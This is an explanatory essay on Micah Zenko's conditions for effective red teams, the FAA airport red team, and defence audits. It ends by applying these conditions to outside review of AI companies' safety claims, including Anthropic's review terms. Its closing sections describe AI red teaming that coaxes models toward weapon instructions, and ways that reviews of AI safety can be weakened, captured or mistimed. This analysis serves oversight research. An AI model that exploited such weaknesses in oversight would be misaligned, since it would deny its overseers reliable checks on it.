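# Micah Zenko's conditions for effective red teams and the outside review of AI safety claims

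## What is a red team, and what does Zenko say makes one work?

A red team is a group that an organisation appoints to challenge its plans, assumptions or defences. The idea is much older than the name. For centuries the Vatican employed a devil's advocate, an official who searched for damaging facts about candidates for sainthood. The word "red" comes from the Soviet Red Army and dates from the 1960s, when American analysts were building war games around an adversary they knew little about. Armies, intelligence agencies, police forces and companies all use red teams today, with very uneven results. In *Red Team* (2015), Micah Zenko, then a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, tried to work out what separates the useful ones from the rest. He drew six practices from interviews with people who do this work, most of which are requirements for the organisation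 that wants the red team.

At the Council on Foreign Relations' launch event for *Red Team* in 2015, Zenko summed up the underlying problem as "you can't grade your own homework." This is partly because people cannot see their own institution clearly. They repeat what they did yesterday, follow procedures they stopped noticing long ago, and come to think like the colleagues they have worked with for years. Zenko said that hiring a more varied staff helps, but the benefit shrinks as newcomers absorb the culture.

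Staff who do see a fault often keep quiet about it, some because they fear retaliation but more because they think nothing will change. One Marine lieutenant colonel told Zenko that he had earned each promotion by anticipating what his boss wanted and doing it before being asked, while the senior officers Zenko interviewed said they begged their staffs for criticism. Zenko's civilian example was General Motors, where employees were told which words to use and avoid when describing safety problems, while the company's faulty ignition switches killed people. He thought a red team with real access might have found the fault, but he would not promise it.

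Zenko sorts red teaming into three kinds of work. In a simulation, people act out an event before it happens. Ahead of the New York marathon, the city's police gathered 40 or 50 officials and gave them fictional emergencies, such as 100 or more runners fainting at mile 16. Officers who had guarded the race for years learned that the organisers could divert it at any point and had spare finish lines. A vulnerability probe tries to defeat a defence in practice. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* recounts that in 2015 government auditors with no special training got weapons and fake explosives past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In alternative analysis, separate people examine a plan or judgement and look for other readings of the evidence. Mal Craghill's *Red Team*, a review of Zenko's book for a Royal Air Force journal, highlights the best-known case. Before the raid on Osama bin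 Laden's compound in Pakistan, the Obama administration used three separate red teams to check the judgement that he was there.

Companies that build AI also face the homework problem, because they assess the safety of their own systems. A company makes a safety claim when it states that the risk from a system is below some level. It may support the claim with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It may also publish a risk report, which sets out its assessment of the risks from its models. The obvious remedy is external review, in which people who do not work for the company examine its safety claims, but external review can fail in many of the same ways as red teams.

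### The six practices

Zenko is wary of the term "best practices." James King notes in *Red Team*, a review for *Small Wars Journal*, that Zenko's chapter on them opens with a quotation telling readers to run when they hear the term. The practices that follow are principles, and how to apply them depends on the case.

Zenko's first condition is that "the boss must buy in", meaning that a leader visibly supports the red team by giving it resources and access and paying attention to its findings. If the leader shows no interest, the people further down see no reason to help. The team then lacks money and time, cannot reach the people and documents it needs, and produces a report that nobody listens to. A leader can also reject a finished report. In The Parallax's interview *Why cybersecurity's future may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*, Zenko discussed a Marine colonel who took a critical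 review to General Stanley McChrystal in Afghanistan. McChrystal accused the colonel of trying to tell him how to run his war. King reads the story as a warning about buy-in and holds that McChrystal was under no obligation to turn the review into policy.

To meet this condition, a leader has to announce the red team, fund it, and make it safe for members to contradict the leader's own policies. The leader also has to meet the team before work starts and say what matters most. Zenko calls this the scoping conversation, and red teamers compare it to therapy. An executive begins by naming quarterly profits. The team asks whether a leak of customers' documents would be worse, and the executive says yes, then hesitates when the team brings up market share or the executive's own job. Many leaders discover that they have never ranked these things. Zenko told The Parallax that nothing else will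 matter if this conversation goes wrong, because the team will put its effort into attacking something the organisation could do without.

The second practice, "outside and objective, while inside and aware", concerns how close the team is to the target institution, the organisation whose plans or defences it examines. A Marine Corps red teamer whose group was too far away told Zenko that they were like children at the kids' table, off in another building, and that nobody paid them much attention. A team that is too close suffers capture, meaning that its members absorb the institution's assumptions, defer to it, and help carry out the plan they were there to question. The team therefore needs independence, meaning freedom to choose its lines of attack and report its findings without control by those under review. It also needs enough inside knowledge to tell the institution something useful.

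Zenko's model is a red team at the UK Ministry of Defence. It works among colleagues who handle training and doctrine, but it picks its own subjects, issues its reports without anyone's approval, and turns away clients who don't intend to act on the results. A leader who wants the same balance between closeness and independence would bring the team in at the start of planning, give it real access, and keep the planners from changing its report.

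"Fearless skeptics with finesse" describes the people on a red team. Many competent staff cannot do the job. Zenko found that some good network defenders cannot imagine harming their colleagues and so never attack in earnest. Others can see the flaw but have a career to protect, so red teamers prize what they call the terminal colonel, an officer who knows the institution thoroughly and has no hope of further promotion. A retired British one-star officer told Zenko that the best red teamer he ever had was a 20-year-old American undergraduate on a summer placement, who did not know people's ranks and said things to senior officials that led them to change part of a defence white paper.

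But fearlessness alone can make a red team's work fail. Hackers who sneer at the IT staff they have just beaten give them an excuse to ignore the security flaw. So a leader picks people with little to lose, and may send someone more tactful to present the results, with screenshots or video to prove the break-in happened.

The fourth practice is to "have a big bag of tricks". King explains that red teamers should always fit their approach to the situation. A red team without a method achieves little, and instructors at the US Army's red-team school compare a group that just sits round a table and thinks hard to someone on a stationary bicycle. If a team has only one method, defenders can discount the result. Zenko met professional hackers who had to "deskill" themselves because, if they broke in with their best techniques, the client's security staff would object that real attackers were never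 that good. They instead used malware that anyone could buy and well-known flaws in Word or Adobe software. Clients can also undermine a test. They often draw its scope so narrowly that it is pointless, or tip off the defenders, who install new monitors or send out warnings about suspicious emails just before it begins. To avoid this, a leader would agree the objective and the limits, leave the method to the team, and keep the date secret.

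Fifth, an institution must "be willing to hear bad news and act on it". Acting on it, or follow-through, means recording a decision on each finding and fixing the problems the organisation accepts. Without follow-through, the weakness remains, and employees who see a senior manager commission a serious critique and then ignore it conclude that the manager does not listen to dissent and that there is no point in speaking up. Zenko later wrote that a probe the institution runs and then ignores "can be far worse than one that is never conducted at all". A leader would decide before commissioning the work whether any finding could change anything, and would afterwards give each accepted finding an owner and a date and check that the fix holds.

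The last practice is "red team just enough, but no more". A good exercise is painful because it questions people's daily work and their relations with colleagues they may sit beside for 16 hours a day. If it is repeated too often, it wears down morale and, as King puts it, the organisation gets nothing done. Red teaming can also be too rare, because people who have had their assumptions shaken drift back to old habits. The sponsor, the senior person who commissions the red team, sets its question and receives its findings, must judge the right amount. When an audience member asked how Zenko would red team his own think tank, he named its computer networks, which foreign governments had reason to attack, and its approaching hundredth anniversary, which he thought was a good time to rethink its strategy.

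At the launch, Zenko said three of the six practices matter most: the boss's buy-in, the team's position, and the willingness to hear bad news and act on it. He left out the practices about talent and technique. That makes sense given his claim that professional intruders always get in. If breaking in is easy, most organisations are unlikely to be held back by a shortage of clever attackers.

### The FAA's airport red team

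The story Zenko called the most heartbreaking in the book concerns the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that oversaw airline security until late 2001. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, the FAA set up a red team of four to eight agents to test airport security under real operating conditions. Bogdan Dzakovic, a former air marshal, joined the team in 1995. Zenko describes him as its head, but Dzakovic called himself a team leader, and the official record names Leo Boivin as the manager.

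The FAA's ordinary inspectors followed a standard protocol, placing a simulated bomb in an uncluttered bag where an X-ray operator could easily see it. The red team hid the device among other objects, as a terrorist might. Its agents also tested metal detectors, explosives-detection machines and the doors to restricted areas, and checked whether airlines unloaded the luggage of passengers who failed to board. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, described a 1996 project at Frankfurt in which the team planned 60 attempts to get a suitcase with a simulated bomb through baggage screening. Screeners missed the first 13. The FAA paused the tests to let the US airlines improve and resumed them a few months later. Screeners missed the next 18 as well, and the FAA ended the project. *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (Dzakovic, 2003), testimony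 to the commission investigating the 11 September attacks, added that where FAA field offices reported screeners catching 90% of test objects, the red team found that they caught about 10%.

Dzakovic said his manager reported to the FAA's associate administrator for security, who reported to the head of the agency, so the red team's findings had few layers of management to pass through. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) found that the trouble began after the reports reached headquarters. The red team sent security headquarters a written report on every mission. Headquarters sent summaries to the field offices that supervised airports day to day, and wrote separately to the airlines demanding corrections. But it did not usually send the field offices copies of those letters or of the airlines' replies, and it did not track whether anyone fixed the problems.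 The red team heard almost nothing back. Dzakovic wrote to the head of the FAA in 1998 and said he never received an acknowledgement.

The FAA could fine airlines, but the fines did little. A penalty could survive a legal challenge only if it rested on tests that met standard criteria known to the airlines' screening contractors. The FAA held that the red team's methods went beyond those criteria, so it could not use its most realistic evidence of failure in an enforcement case. The fines were also small. The Associated Press, in *AP analysis shows FAA levies few fines for security lapses* (2001), counted more than 19,500 enforcement actions against airlines and airports between 1990 and 2000. The FAA proposed a fine in 26% of them and sought $28.5 million in total, less than a major airline spent on a week's fuel. It then settled many cases for less than it had proposed. After an undercover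 agent walked into a secure area at Detroit's airport, the FAA proposed a fine of $11,000 and settled for $6,000.

About a month after the attacks of September 2001, Dzakovic filed a whistleblower disclosure alleging that managers had deliberately suppressed the findings to protect the airlines. He said they had told agents not to write up certain results, kept them from returning to airports that did badly, and from August 1999 made them warn local FAA staff before some tests. The Inspector General investigated and found no evidence of deliberate suppression. Managers had required the advance warnings, but Boivin said these were meant to save wasted trips to airports where the machines were out of order, and failure rates rose slightly after the warnings began. FAA staff had also followed up at Frankfurt by training screeners with X-ray images of the test bags, though nobody told the red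 team. Dzakovic rejected much of this and complained that investigators had not interviewed many of his witnesses.

In March 2003 the Special Counsel reported to the President that the Inspector General's work had confirmed the main charge in the disclosure, that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the programme and so created a substantial and specific danger to the public. She also objected that the government had not identified the managers responsible or explained how it would hold them to account. The head of the new Transportation Security Administration, which had taken over airport screening, conceded that under the old system staff had been "sending reports to headquarters that were never acted upon".

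Zenko describes the red team a little more favourably than the record supports. He told his audience that the red teaming was done correctly and faithfully, but the Inspector General found that the team had no standard operating procedures, only a loose 1994 document that did not specify how to choose airports, what a report should contain or who was responsible for following up. Some of the weakness therefore came from how managers had designed the programme from the start. His main lesson still holds, because the agents were skilled, their tests were realistic and the results reached the right people, yet many of the same security gaps remained when the Inspector General's staff ran their own tests after the attacks.

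Zenko conceded that acting on the red team's findings might not have prevented the attacks, and claimed only that it would have raised awareness of the threat and improved the security culture. The evidence supports his caution. In *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* (2004), 9/11 Commission staff thought it most likely that a number of the hijackers carried utility or pocket knives with blades under four inches. The rules allowed these knives, so a screener who found one would have handed it back. In a later report, Commission staff noted that the FAA did not test checkpoints for knives, and that the red team's tests in 2000 and 2001 concentrated on explosives. Acting on every finding would have closed the security gaps the team had found, but the hijackers probably did not need any of them. This points to a weakness in the scope of the tests.

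### What red teams should leave to others

Zenko wants red teams to be heard clearly but to have very little power. He said at the launch that they are "never determinative". They supply analysis that an institution might not produce by itself, and the leader still decides. McChrystal, for example, was free to reject the Marine colonel's conclusions. Zenko does require the leader to hear the findings and make a real decision about them.

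Zenko also argues that a red team should not write the replacement for a plan it has criticised, because people become attached to their own plans, just as executives become attached to a deal. A red team that drafts the new strategy ends up defending it, and the organisation is again reviewing its own work. He does expect red teams to make recommendations, such as specific repairs for a weakness they have exposed, but the staff who will run the operations should be the ones to redesign them.

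Those recommendations should be few, ranked and feasible, and each should come with a timetable. When a member of the launch audience worried about a red team that returns with a thousand findings, Zenko replied that most leaders want to hear the three things they really need to do, and why. A firm with a small security budget gains nothing from a briefing on the most advanced malware. Timing matters as well. Red teamers talk of the "seagull", who arrives at the last minute, makes a mess on the plan and flies away. The early scoping conversation, in which the team learns what its host could plausibly change, helps prevent both impractical advice and late arrival. Zenko does not dwell on the risk that a team that reports only what its host can readily fix may leave out the most important finding, so the ranking has to reflect danger as well as convenience.

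On who should do the work, Zenko's own preference is for internal teams whose members serve for a limited time. In-house people have not given up on the institution, he argued, and they have no profit motive to make a bang and then leave. He was sceptical of what outside consultants say about their record, because they tell only stories of success and blame the client for the rest. (He has since become one. Zenko (2025), in *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming*, describes moving to McChrystal Group, a consultancy, to apply red-team tools with companies and governments.)

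The short terms keep an in-house team from capture. A new member sees the organisation differently and feels freer to speak, while a permanent member loses touch with what the institution is doing. The work is also tiring. Members of an Israeli military intelligence unit that argues the opposite of the prevailing view last two or three years at most. People who rotate back to ordinary jobs keep some of the red-team habit, although Zenko admits it wears off.

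## Do official guides and the evidence support Zenko's conditions?

*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) set out most of the same conditions twelve years before Zenko's book. It was written by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a federal committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. The board's chairman called the Defense Department's record with red teams "mixed at best".

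The task force attributed most failures to the difficulty of staying independent while working closely with the people under challenge. A bureaucracy can capture a red team, or the team can capture itself by trying to work out what its sponsor really wants. A team too far from the decisions is marginalized, and one with too little contact with the people it is challenging becomes "just another sideline critic". Task force members added that they had rarely received a clear objective when they served on red teams themselves. Zenko later heard similar accounts of the kids' table, capture and the scoping conversation. The task force also warned that decision makers lose confidence in a red team that leaks its findings to outsiders, a risk that none of Zenko's six practices covers.

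The task force wanted red teams to have "top cover", meaning a charter, a suitable reporting line and the protection of senior people, sometimes at the very top. Top cover keeps the team independent and helps ensure that leaders consider its work seriously, though they remain free to reject it. The task force also wanted "independence with accountability". A programme's managers should not control the team that challenges it, but the team has to deliver relevant work on time and keep it confidential.

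One Navy programme had kept such an arrangement going for about thirty years. The Navy set it up in the early 1970s to look for weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit to threaten US submarines carrying nuclear missiles. The programme had a widely accepted purpose, steady funding, very able staff, access to the details of the submarines and freedom to criticise. It reported directly to a senior official who was outside the submarine programme's management and could order corrections. That reporting line alone covers all three of the practices Zenko thinks matter most. The task force gave these principles much of the credit for the programme's long life, but steady money and a Cold War mission might have kept it alive even if few of its findings had mattered.

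Another of the task force's examples shows that good technical work can achieve little without a way to reach decision-makers. For over ten years, small groups of young officers and civilian engineers worked on a missile defence project, building devices to defeat US missile defences with ordinary commercial software and machine tools and no classified information. Several of the devices worked in flight tests, but the task force could not tell whether the project had had much effect on the missile defence programme.

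The task force disagrees with Zenko on one point, his view that a red team should not write the replacement for a plan it has criticised. It only partly agreed with him about ordinary projects. For crises that threaten a whole organisation, it wanted the red team to create alternatives, plan how to carry out the chosen one and manage the transition for several months, which would soon give the team its own plan to defend.

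The task force cannot have copied its list from Zenko, so their agreement is some evidence for his conditions. But both based their conclusions on the experience of people who had worked with red teams, many of whom came from the same American defence circles. Neither compared red teams that met the conditions with red teams that did not.

### The British guidance

The UK Ministry of Defence first published guidance on red teaming in 2010 and published a second edition of its *Red Teaming Guide* in 2013. The Guide covered the use of independent red teams to support decisions. In 2021 the ministry replaced it with the *Red Teaming Handbook*, which keeps a chapter on formal teams but mostly covers techniques that people can use on their own work.

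In that chapter, the ministry makes the sponsor responsible for starting the process, setting the "exam question", defining the scope and supplying any authority the team needs. The sponsor must also be ready to accept and act on the findings, and must make the wider organisation more open to criticism. These duties match Zenko's first and fifth practices, although "accept" goes further than Zenko, who lets a leader hear the findings and reject them. The chapter covers how to report findings tactfully, but it has no step for assigning each finding an owner or checking that the problem has been fixed.

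The ministry is more even-handed than Zenko about outside teams. Outsiders have no stake in the plan, bring fresh eyes and may know things the planners do not. They can also be slow to set up and expensive, and the planners may resent them or dismiss them as inexpert. An unscrupulous sponsor can even use them for what the ministry calls "hatchet jobs". The ministry allows teams of two to 20 people but recommends four to eight, ideally six, because smaller teams lack variety of thought and each person contributes less in larger ones. It prefers to mix experts on the subject with clever people who know nothing about it, and to form a team for a particular project rather than keep a standing one.

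That last piece of advice fits poorly with the British team Zenko admired. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that the team, which he visited in Swindon, was a standing one whose members served for a short while and then moved on. Its freedom to choose its own subjects also conflicts with the Handbook, which has a sponsor set the question. Zenko is not quite consistent on this point either. According to Jason Begley's review of *Red Team*, one of the book's five worst practices is the freelance red team that sets its own scope or lacks the organisation's endorsement. Presumably Zenko does not count the Swindon team as freelance because the ministry had given it the freedom to choose.

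The biggest change in 2021 was the move to a "red team mindset", a habit of testing one's own everyday decisions with quick techniques. The ministry made the change because formal teams take time and people that a busy headquarters may not have, and events can move faster than the teams can work. But people who use the mindset are grading their own homework, which Zenko says they cannot do. The ministry partly concedes this, saying that the slower techniques work best with a separate team and that playing devil's advocate against one's own plan takes "some tricky mental gymnastics".

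Formal teams continued to operate. Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023), a government blog post, describes a defence ministry office of about 25 people that advises the Defence Secretary. The office had run almost 40 formal red team exercises in two and a half years, as well as dozens of informal ones. The post gives no figure for how many changed a decision.

### How good is Zenko's evidence?

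Zenko interviewed over 200 people for the book, which has seventeen case studies by the Council on Foreign Relations' count. That is a lot of material on a subject that few people had studied, and interviews are a sensible way to learn why staff keep quiet or how a client spoils a test. They are much weaker evidence of which conditions make red teams succeed. *Friendly Fire* (2015), the Foreign Policy Research Institute's review of the book, describes its evidence as "numerous anecdotes" from military, intelligence and business practice. The book has no comparison group. To show that a leader's buy-in matters, Zenko would have needed to measure and compare the outcomes of similar red teams with and without it.

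The people Zenko interviewed had a personal stake in how they explained their results. A red teamer whose report changed nothing will naturally say that the boss did not care. Zenko distrusted consultants' success stories for much the same reason, but military red teamers could be biased too.

The first condition, leader buy-in, also risks being circular. If buy-in means that the leader pays attention to the findings, and effectiveness means that the organisation acts on them, the condition is nearly true by definition. Testing it requires measuring the leader's support before the findings arrive, for example by looking at the team's budget and access, and then counting what the organisation fixed.

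### What auditors found when they checked for repairs

Follow-through is easier to measure than buy-in, because an auditor can check whether a weakness is still there. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General did this for *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012). Auditors looked at four red teams that attack the military's own computer networks, run by the Army, Navy, Air Force and National Security Agency, and at six organisations those teams had tested. The organisations had fixed 44 of 59 vulnerabilities. None of the six had properly tracked or reported what the red teams found.

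The 15 vulnerabilities went uncorrected for mostly mundane reasons. Staff assumed that somebody had already made the repair, had no money for it, could not find a solution, or had never heard of the problem. The red teams were also partly to blame. One Air Force team left 14 of its 28 findings out of its report on an air base, including secret information on an unclassified network, because its commander thought they were not significant enough. Another Air Force mission, at a headquarters in Kansas, produced no written report because the commander considered a briefing to the chief information officer sufficient. Some of the staff responsible for repairs there did not know about some of the problems, and five of the ten vulnerabilities remained uncorrected, compared with 10 of 49 elsewhere.

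The Kansas case fits Zenko's fifth practice, but it shows at most an association. Kansas also lacked money for one of the repairs, and six organisations are too few to separate the effect of a missing report from that of a small budget. The overall figure also complicates the lesson of the FAA case, because these organisations fixed about three quarters of the findings with almost no system for tracking them.

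In a 2020 audit, the Inspector General again found the department's repairs haphazard, according to Nextgov's *DOD's Inconsistent Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities Is a Waste, Pentagon's Watchdog Says* (2020). The Joint Staff agreed to rewrite its instructions to require military organisations to address red teams' findings and report what they had done. In June 2026 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General still listed four recommendations from that audit as open. One was for US Southern Command to rank its unrepaired vulnerabilities by risk and deal with the worst immediately. The other three concerned the number of red teams the department needs, their training and their tools.

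A second case comes from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the FAA's successor in airport security. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, observed 26 covert tests of airport screening and examined what the TSA did with the results. It released the public version of its report, *Aviation Security*, in 2019. In 2015 the TSA had created an agency-wide process for fixing system-wide weaknesses. Its testers submitted nine vulnerabilities to that process, but by September 2018 the TSA had formally resolved none of them. In some cases officials took up to seven months to decide which office should start work.

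Unlike the FAA, the TSA had a formal process for acting on bad news, but the process still did not work. GAO attributed this partly to a lack of deadlines. In 2019 the TSA rewrote the rules to require that each vulnerability have an owner and a plan within 60 days and a senior executive as its sponsor. Missed deadlines would be reported to the agency's leaders. GAO closed all nine of its recommendations as implemented, which means that the TSA had changed its procedures, but not necessarily that it had fixed the original nine weaknesses. Comparing repair times before and after the change would help show whether the deadlines sped up repairs, though other changes at the agency might explain any difference.

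The tests themselves had weaknesses. One of the TSA's two testing offices chose its scenarios largely by professional judgement and made little use of the agency's own assessments of likely threats. The TSA later reviewed its results, decided they were not reliable enough to describe the country as a whole, and designed a new testing programme. Zenko's fourth practice concerns method, and he ranked it below follow-through, but an agency that follows through fully on poor tests will repair the wrong things.

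### Does it matter whether the critic means it?

Experiments can show cause and effect because the researcher decides who faces which kind of critic. The experiments closest to Zenko's concerns compare a sincere dissenter with someone assigned to play devil's advocate. They are relevant to his third practice, about the people on a red team, and partly to his second, about their independence.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an early experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues. Each participant considered a case about compensation and exchanged views with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some groups the third agreed as well, and in others the third argued for a high sum, either out of apparent conviction or because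 the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments for a high sum were the same word for word in both cases. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and noted which were the participant's own and which repeated what others had said. Participants who had faced the devil's advocate tended to produce thoughts that supported their original view.

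Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it helps if the group knows what the devil's advocate really believes. In one version the advocate's real view matched the assigned one, in another it did not, and in a third the group was not told. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. The sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate.

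Other research supports using a devil's advocate. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier studies found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise say that devil's advocacy had improved group performance over approaches that relied on expert advice without conflict. These findings are compatible with Nemeth's because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. Together, they suggest that an assigned critic helps, but less than a sincere one.

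Zenko asks for finesse because criticism also has drawbacks. *Uncovering hidden profiles*, an experiment with teams whose members each held different relevant information, found that groups using a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply talked. It also found more personal friction in the devil's advocate groups, which might make their decisions harder to carry out. De Dreu and Weingart add that the benefit of disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict intensifies.

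How far these findings apply to red teams is a matter of judgement, because the experiments were short and measured thoughts and decisions in made-up tasks, while a red team may spend months on a real plan. Red team members are assigned to criticise, but if they choose their own line of attack and find their own evidence, they may come to believe what they are arguing. Nemeth's results would then count less against them, because they would be closer to sincere dissenters. Zenko would probably agree, since the ad hoc devil's advocate is another of his five worst practices. A sponsor who takes the experiments seriously would pick at least some people who already doubt the plan.

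The UK ministry does recommend devil's advocates, and suggests that team members take turns in the role. It also warns that if people give the challenge only "lip service", they may miss the important points and become more confident in a plan because it seems to have passed a test. The ministry offers no data for this. Nemeth's first experiment makes the warning plausible, since a staged critic led people to bolster their existing views, but she measured their thoughts, not their confidence. The warning applies well beyond devil's advocates. If it is right, a token red team does harm even when it costs almost nothing, because leaders will take risks they would otherwise have checked.

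None of these audits or experiments varied how much a leader supported a red team or how often an organisation used one, so the evidence for Zenko's first and last practices still comes mainly from what practitioners say.

### How Zenko's own views have changed

Zenko had become gloomier about the first practice by the time he wrote *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*, six months after the book came out. At the launch he had described senior officers begging their staffs for criticism. After dozens of talks to companies, commands and universities, he concluded that leaders see no benefit in hearing challenging views. They think they already know what is going on, or that someone will warn them in time. They will let a red team look at how work gets done, but resist when it turns to the vision and assumptions behind the work. They also find it easier to study a rival than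 themselves. Junior staff would tell him after his talks how much they wanted a red team, but when he followed up, none could report that anything had happened. He said these remarks applied mainly to alternative analysis and less to break-in tests.

If he is right, leaders are least likely to support red teaming that questions their organisation's basic ideas. A leader can sincerely support red teaming and still steer it towards testing passwords and doors. Zenko thought leaders needed a simple handbook that included a method for ensuring that someone deals with the problems a red team uncovers. The British had published guidance years before, but their 2021 edition shows that this method is the easiest part to leave out.

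By 2025 Zenko was selling red team work as a consultant, and his advice had shifted, though some of it follows from the book. He says red teaming should come as early as possible and be used rarely, only for the most novel and consequential decisions. The Defense Science Board had been more cautious about timing, warning that heavy-handed early criticism can kill a promising idea.

The rest is harder to reconcile with the book. Zenko now recommends a large group drawn from all levels and departments, partly because people who have had a say will support the decision. That is a good reason to consult staff, but finding out whether the plan is wrong is a different purpose, and people who expect to carry out a plan are not outside it. He also writes that "you can train (nearly) anyone to be a proficient red teamer". In 2015 he had said that red teamers were "almost universally" strange and that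 it was hard to teach people to be different on a large scale. He had also said that the US Army's school had tried to change how all officers think and had settled for training a smaller number of specialists.

Ten years of practice may have shown Zenko that his earlier view was wrong. He is also describing strategy workshops, which he separates from the work of hackers, and ordinary employees may well be able to question a product launch even if they could never break into a network. But large workshops and training for everyone are also services a consultancy can sell. His article names no client and describes no failed engagement, and he had once criticised consultants for the same habit.

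## How do the conditions change when outsiders review an AI company's safety claims?

In the AI industry, red teaming usually means trying to make a finished model misbehave, such as by coaxing it to explain how to build a weapon. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, complain that this leaves out most of the original idea. They cite both Zenko's book and the UK Ministry of Defence's Handbook, and argue that red teaming began as a way to question plans and assumptions before an organisation commits to them. They want it to start when someone first proposes an AI system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and to continue until the system is retired. They also want companies to track each finding, fix it and check that the fix causes no new problem. Without that, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". This is close to Zenko's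 fifth practice, although they cite him for a different point, that red teaming needs a team with varied expertise.

They argue their case without measuring what companies do. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six published exercises, most of them run by AI companies. The goals were often vague, and some testers with little time kept attacking the same kind of weakness because it was easy to get harmful output there. The organisers of only half the exercises published specific examples of what went wrong. Feffer and colleagues cite Zenko only for the history of red teaming.

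The British guidance has readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI risk is a major concern. In *Resource for criticisms and red teaming*, Vaintrob and Moorhouse (2022) define red teaming in much the same words as the ministry, and they offered $200 for notes on its Handbook. They mostly advise critics, for example to pick an important target and to contact an organisation before publishing. They say much less about what the organisation should do with the criticism.

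### Pressure on AI red teams

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red team generative AI or work closely with those who do. They sorted the obstacles to red teaming into resistance, inertia and mediocrity.

Red teams met resistance because testing usually began after developers had built the software, so a serious finding threatened the release. One red teamer's group got into the back end of a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. The defenders could not repair the flaw, which lay in the system's architecture, and furious managers ordered the group to stop. Another red teamer said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to save a lot of trouble later.

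Red teamers showed inertia when they knew too much about how the developers had trained a model and looked for flaws where the developers had already built defences. Mediocrity meant doing the minimum that regulators required. One tester checked whether a chatbot would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry, since regulators would target the worst.

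Ren and colleagues cannot show how common these problems are, because their sample is small, more than half the participants had under a year's experience, and many of them tested for offensive or misleading content, which is very different from catastrophic risk. But the two men who described pressure to go easy on the defenders both worked for outsourcing firms that test other companies' systems, so hiring outsiders does not by itself prevent capture.

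### Who wants the review?

In Zenko's model, a leader commissions a red team to learn something. An AI company that publishes a safety claim also wants customers, regulators and the public to believe it. Its leaders may welcome the credibility of a review but dislike the findings. They also control most of what a reviewer needs, including the models, the internal documents, the staff's time and the timetable.

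Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its terms for external review in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The terms give reviewers generous access. They receive the full risk report, except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering their questions. Reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. Their task is much closer to alternative analysis than to an attack on a finished model.

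The scope is narrower than it looks, because the reviewers start from a report that Anthropic wrote about risks it identified. They can point out a risk that Anthropic left out, but Anthropic does not promise them any evidence about it. The FAA's red team had a similar gap in its coverage of knives.

The timing is worse because the outside review arrives too late to inform the company's original decision, though a critical review could persuade it to reverse that decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the company's board, and asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have already approved it. Anthropic also publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each new model, so many of the models under review are already in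 public use. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board considers the report.

Anthropic must commission a review only when the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not tell whether to agree with its conclusions. Roughly, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and will probably speed it up further. Anthropic has a good reason to publish more, since a fuller public report removes the duty to commission a review. But the company itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

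The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees outside Anthropic's management who elect a majority of its board. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an external review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The Navy's submarine programme was similar, but the official who received its findings could order corrections. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust must approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI poses similar risks anyway.

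### Who controls the reviewer?

Anthropic bars reviewing organisations that have a financial interest in the company. Individual reviewers and their superiors may not have such an interest either, and they may not be related to, live with or be in a relationship with an Anthropic employee. Anthropic has no rule about friendships, fees or the hope of a future job there. Companies pay their financial auditors too, and a fee need not corrupt a reviewer, but who can end the arrangement matters more than the fee.

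That makes the wish to be invited back a harder problem than payment. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and an organisation that specialises in reviewing those models needs the companies' cooperation for its next project. Its position is similar to that of an officer who needs his boss's approval for his next promotion. Anthropic says reviewers should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on it and similar companies. That is a weak test, because an organisation that got nine tenths of its income from AI companies would pass it. Requiring the trust's approval probably gives better protection, since executives would need it to replace a harsh reviewer with a friendly one. Zenko's terminal colonel suggests also including some reviewers who will never again need access from the company.

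Control over publication also matters. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their findings. They must protect confidential information, such as a model's architecture or cost, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

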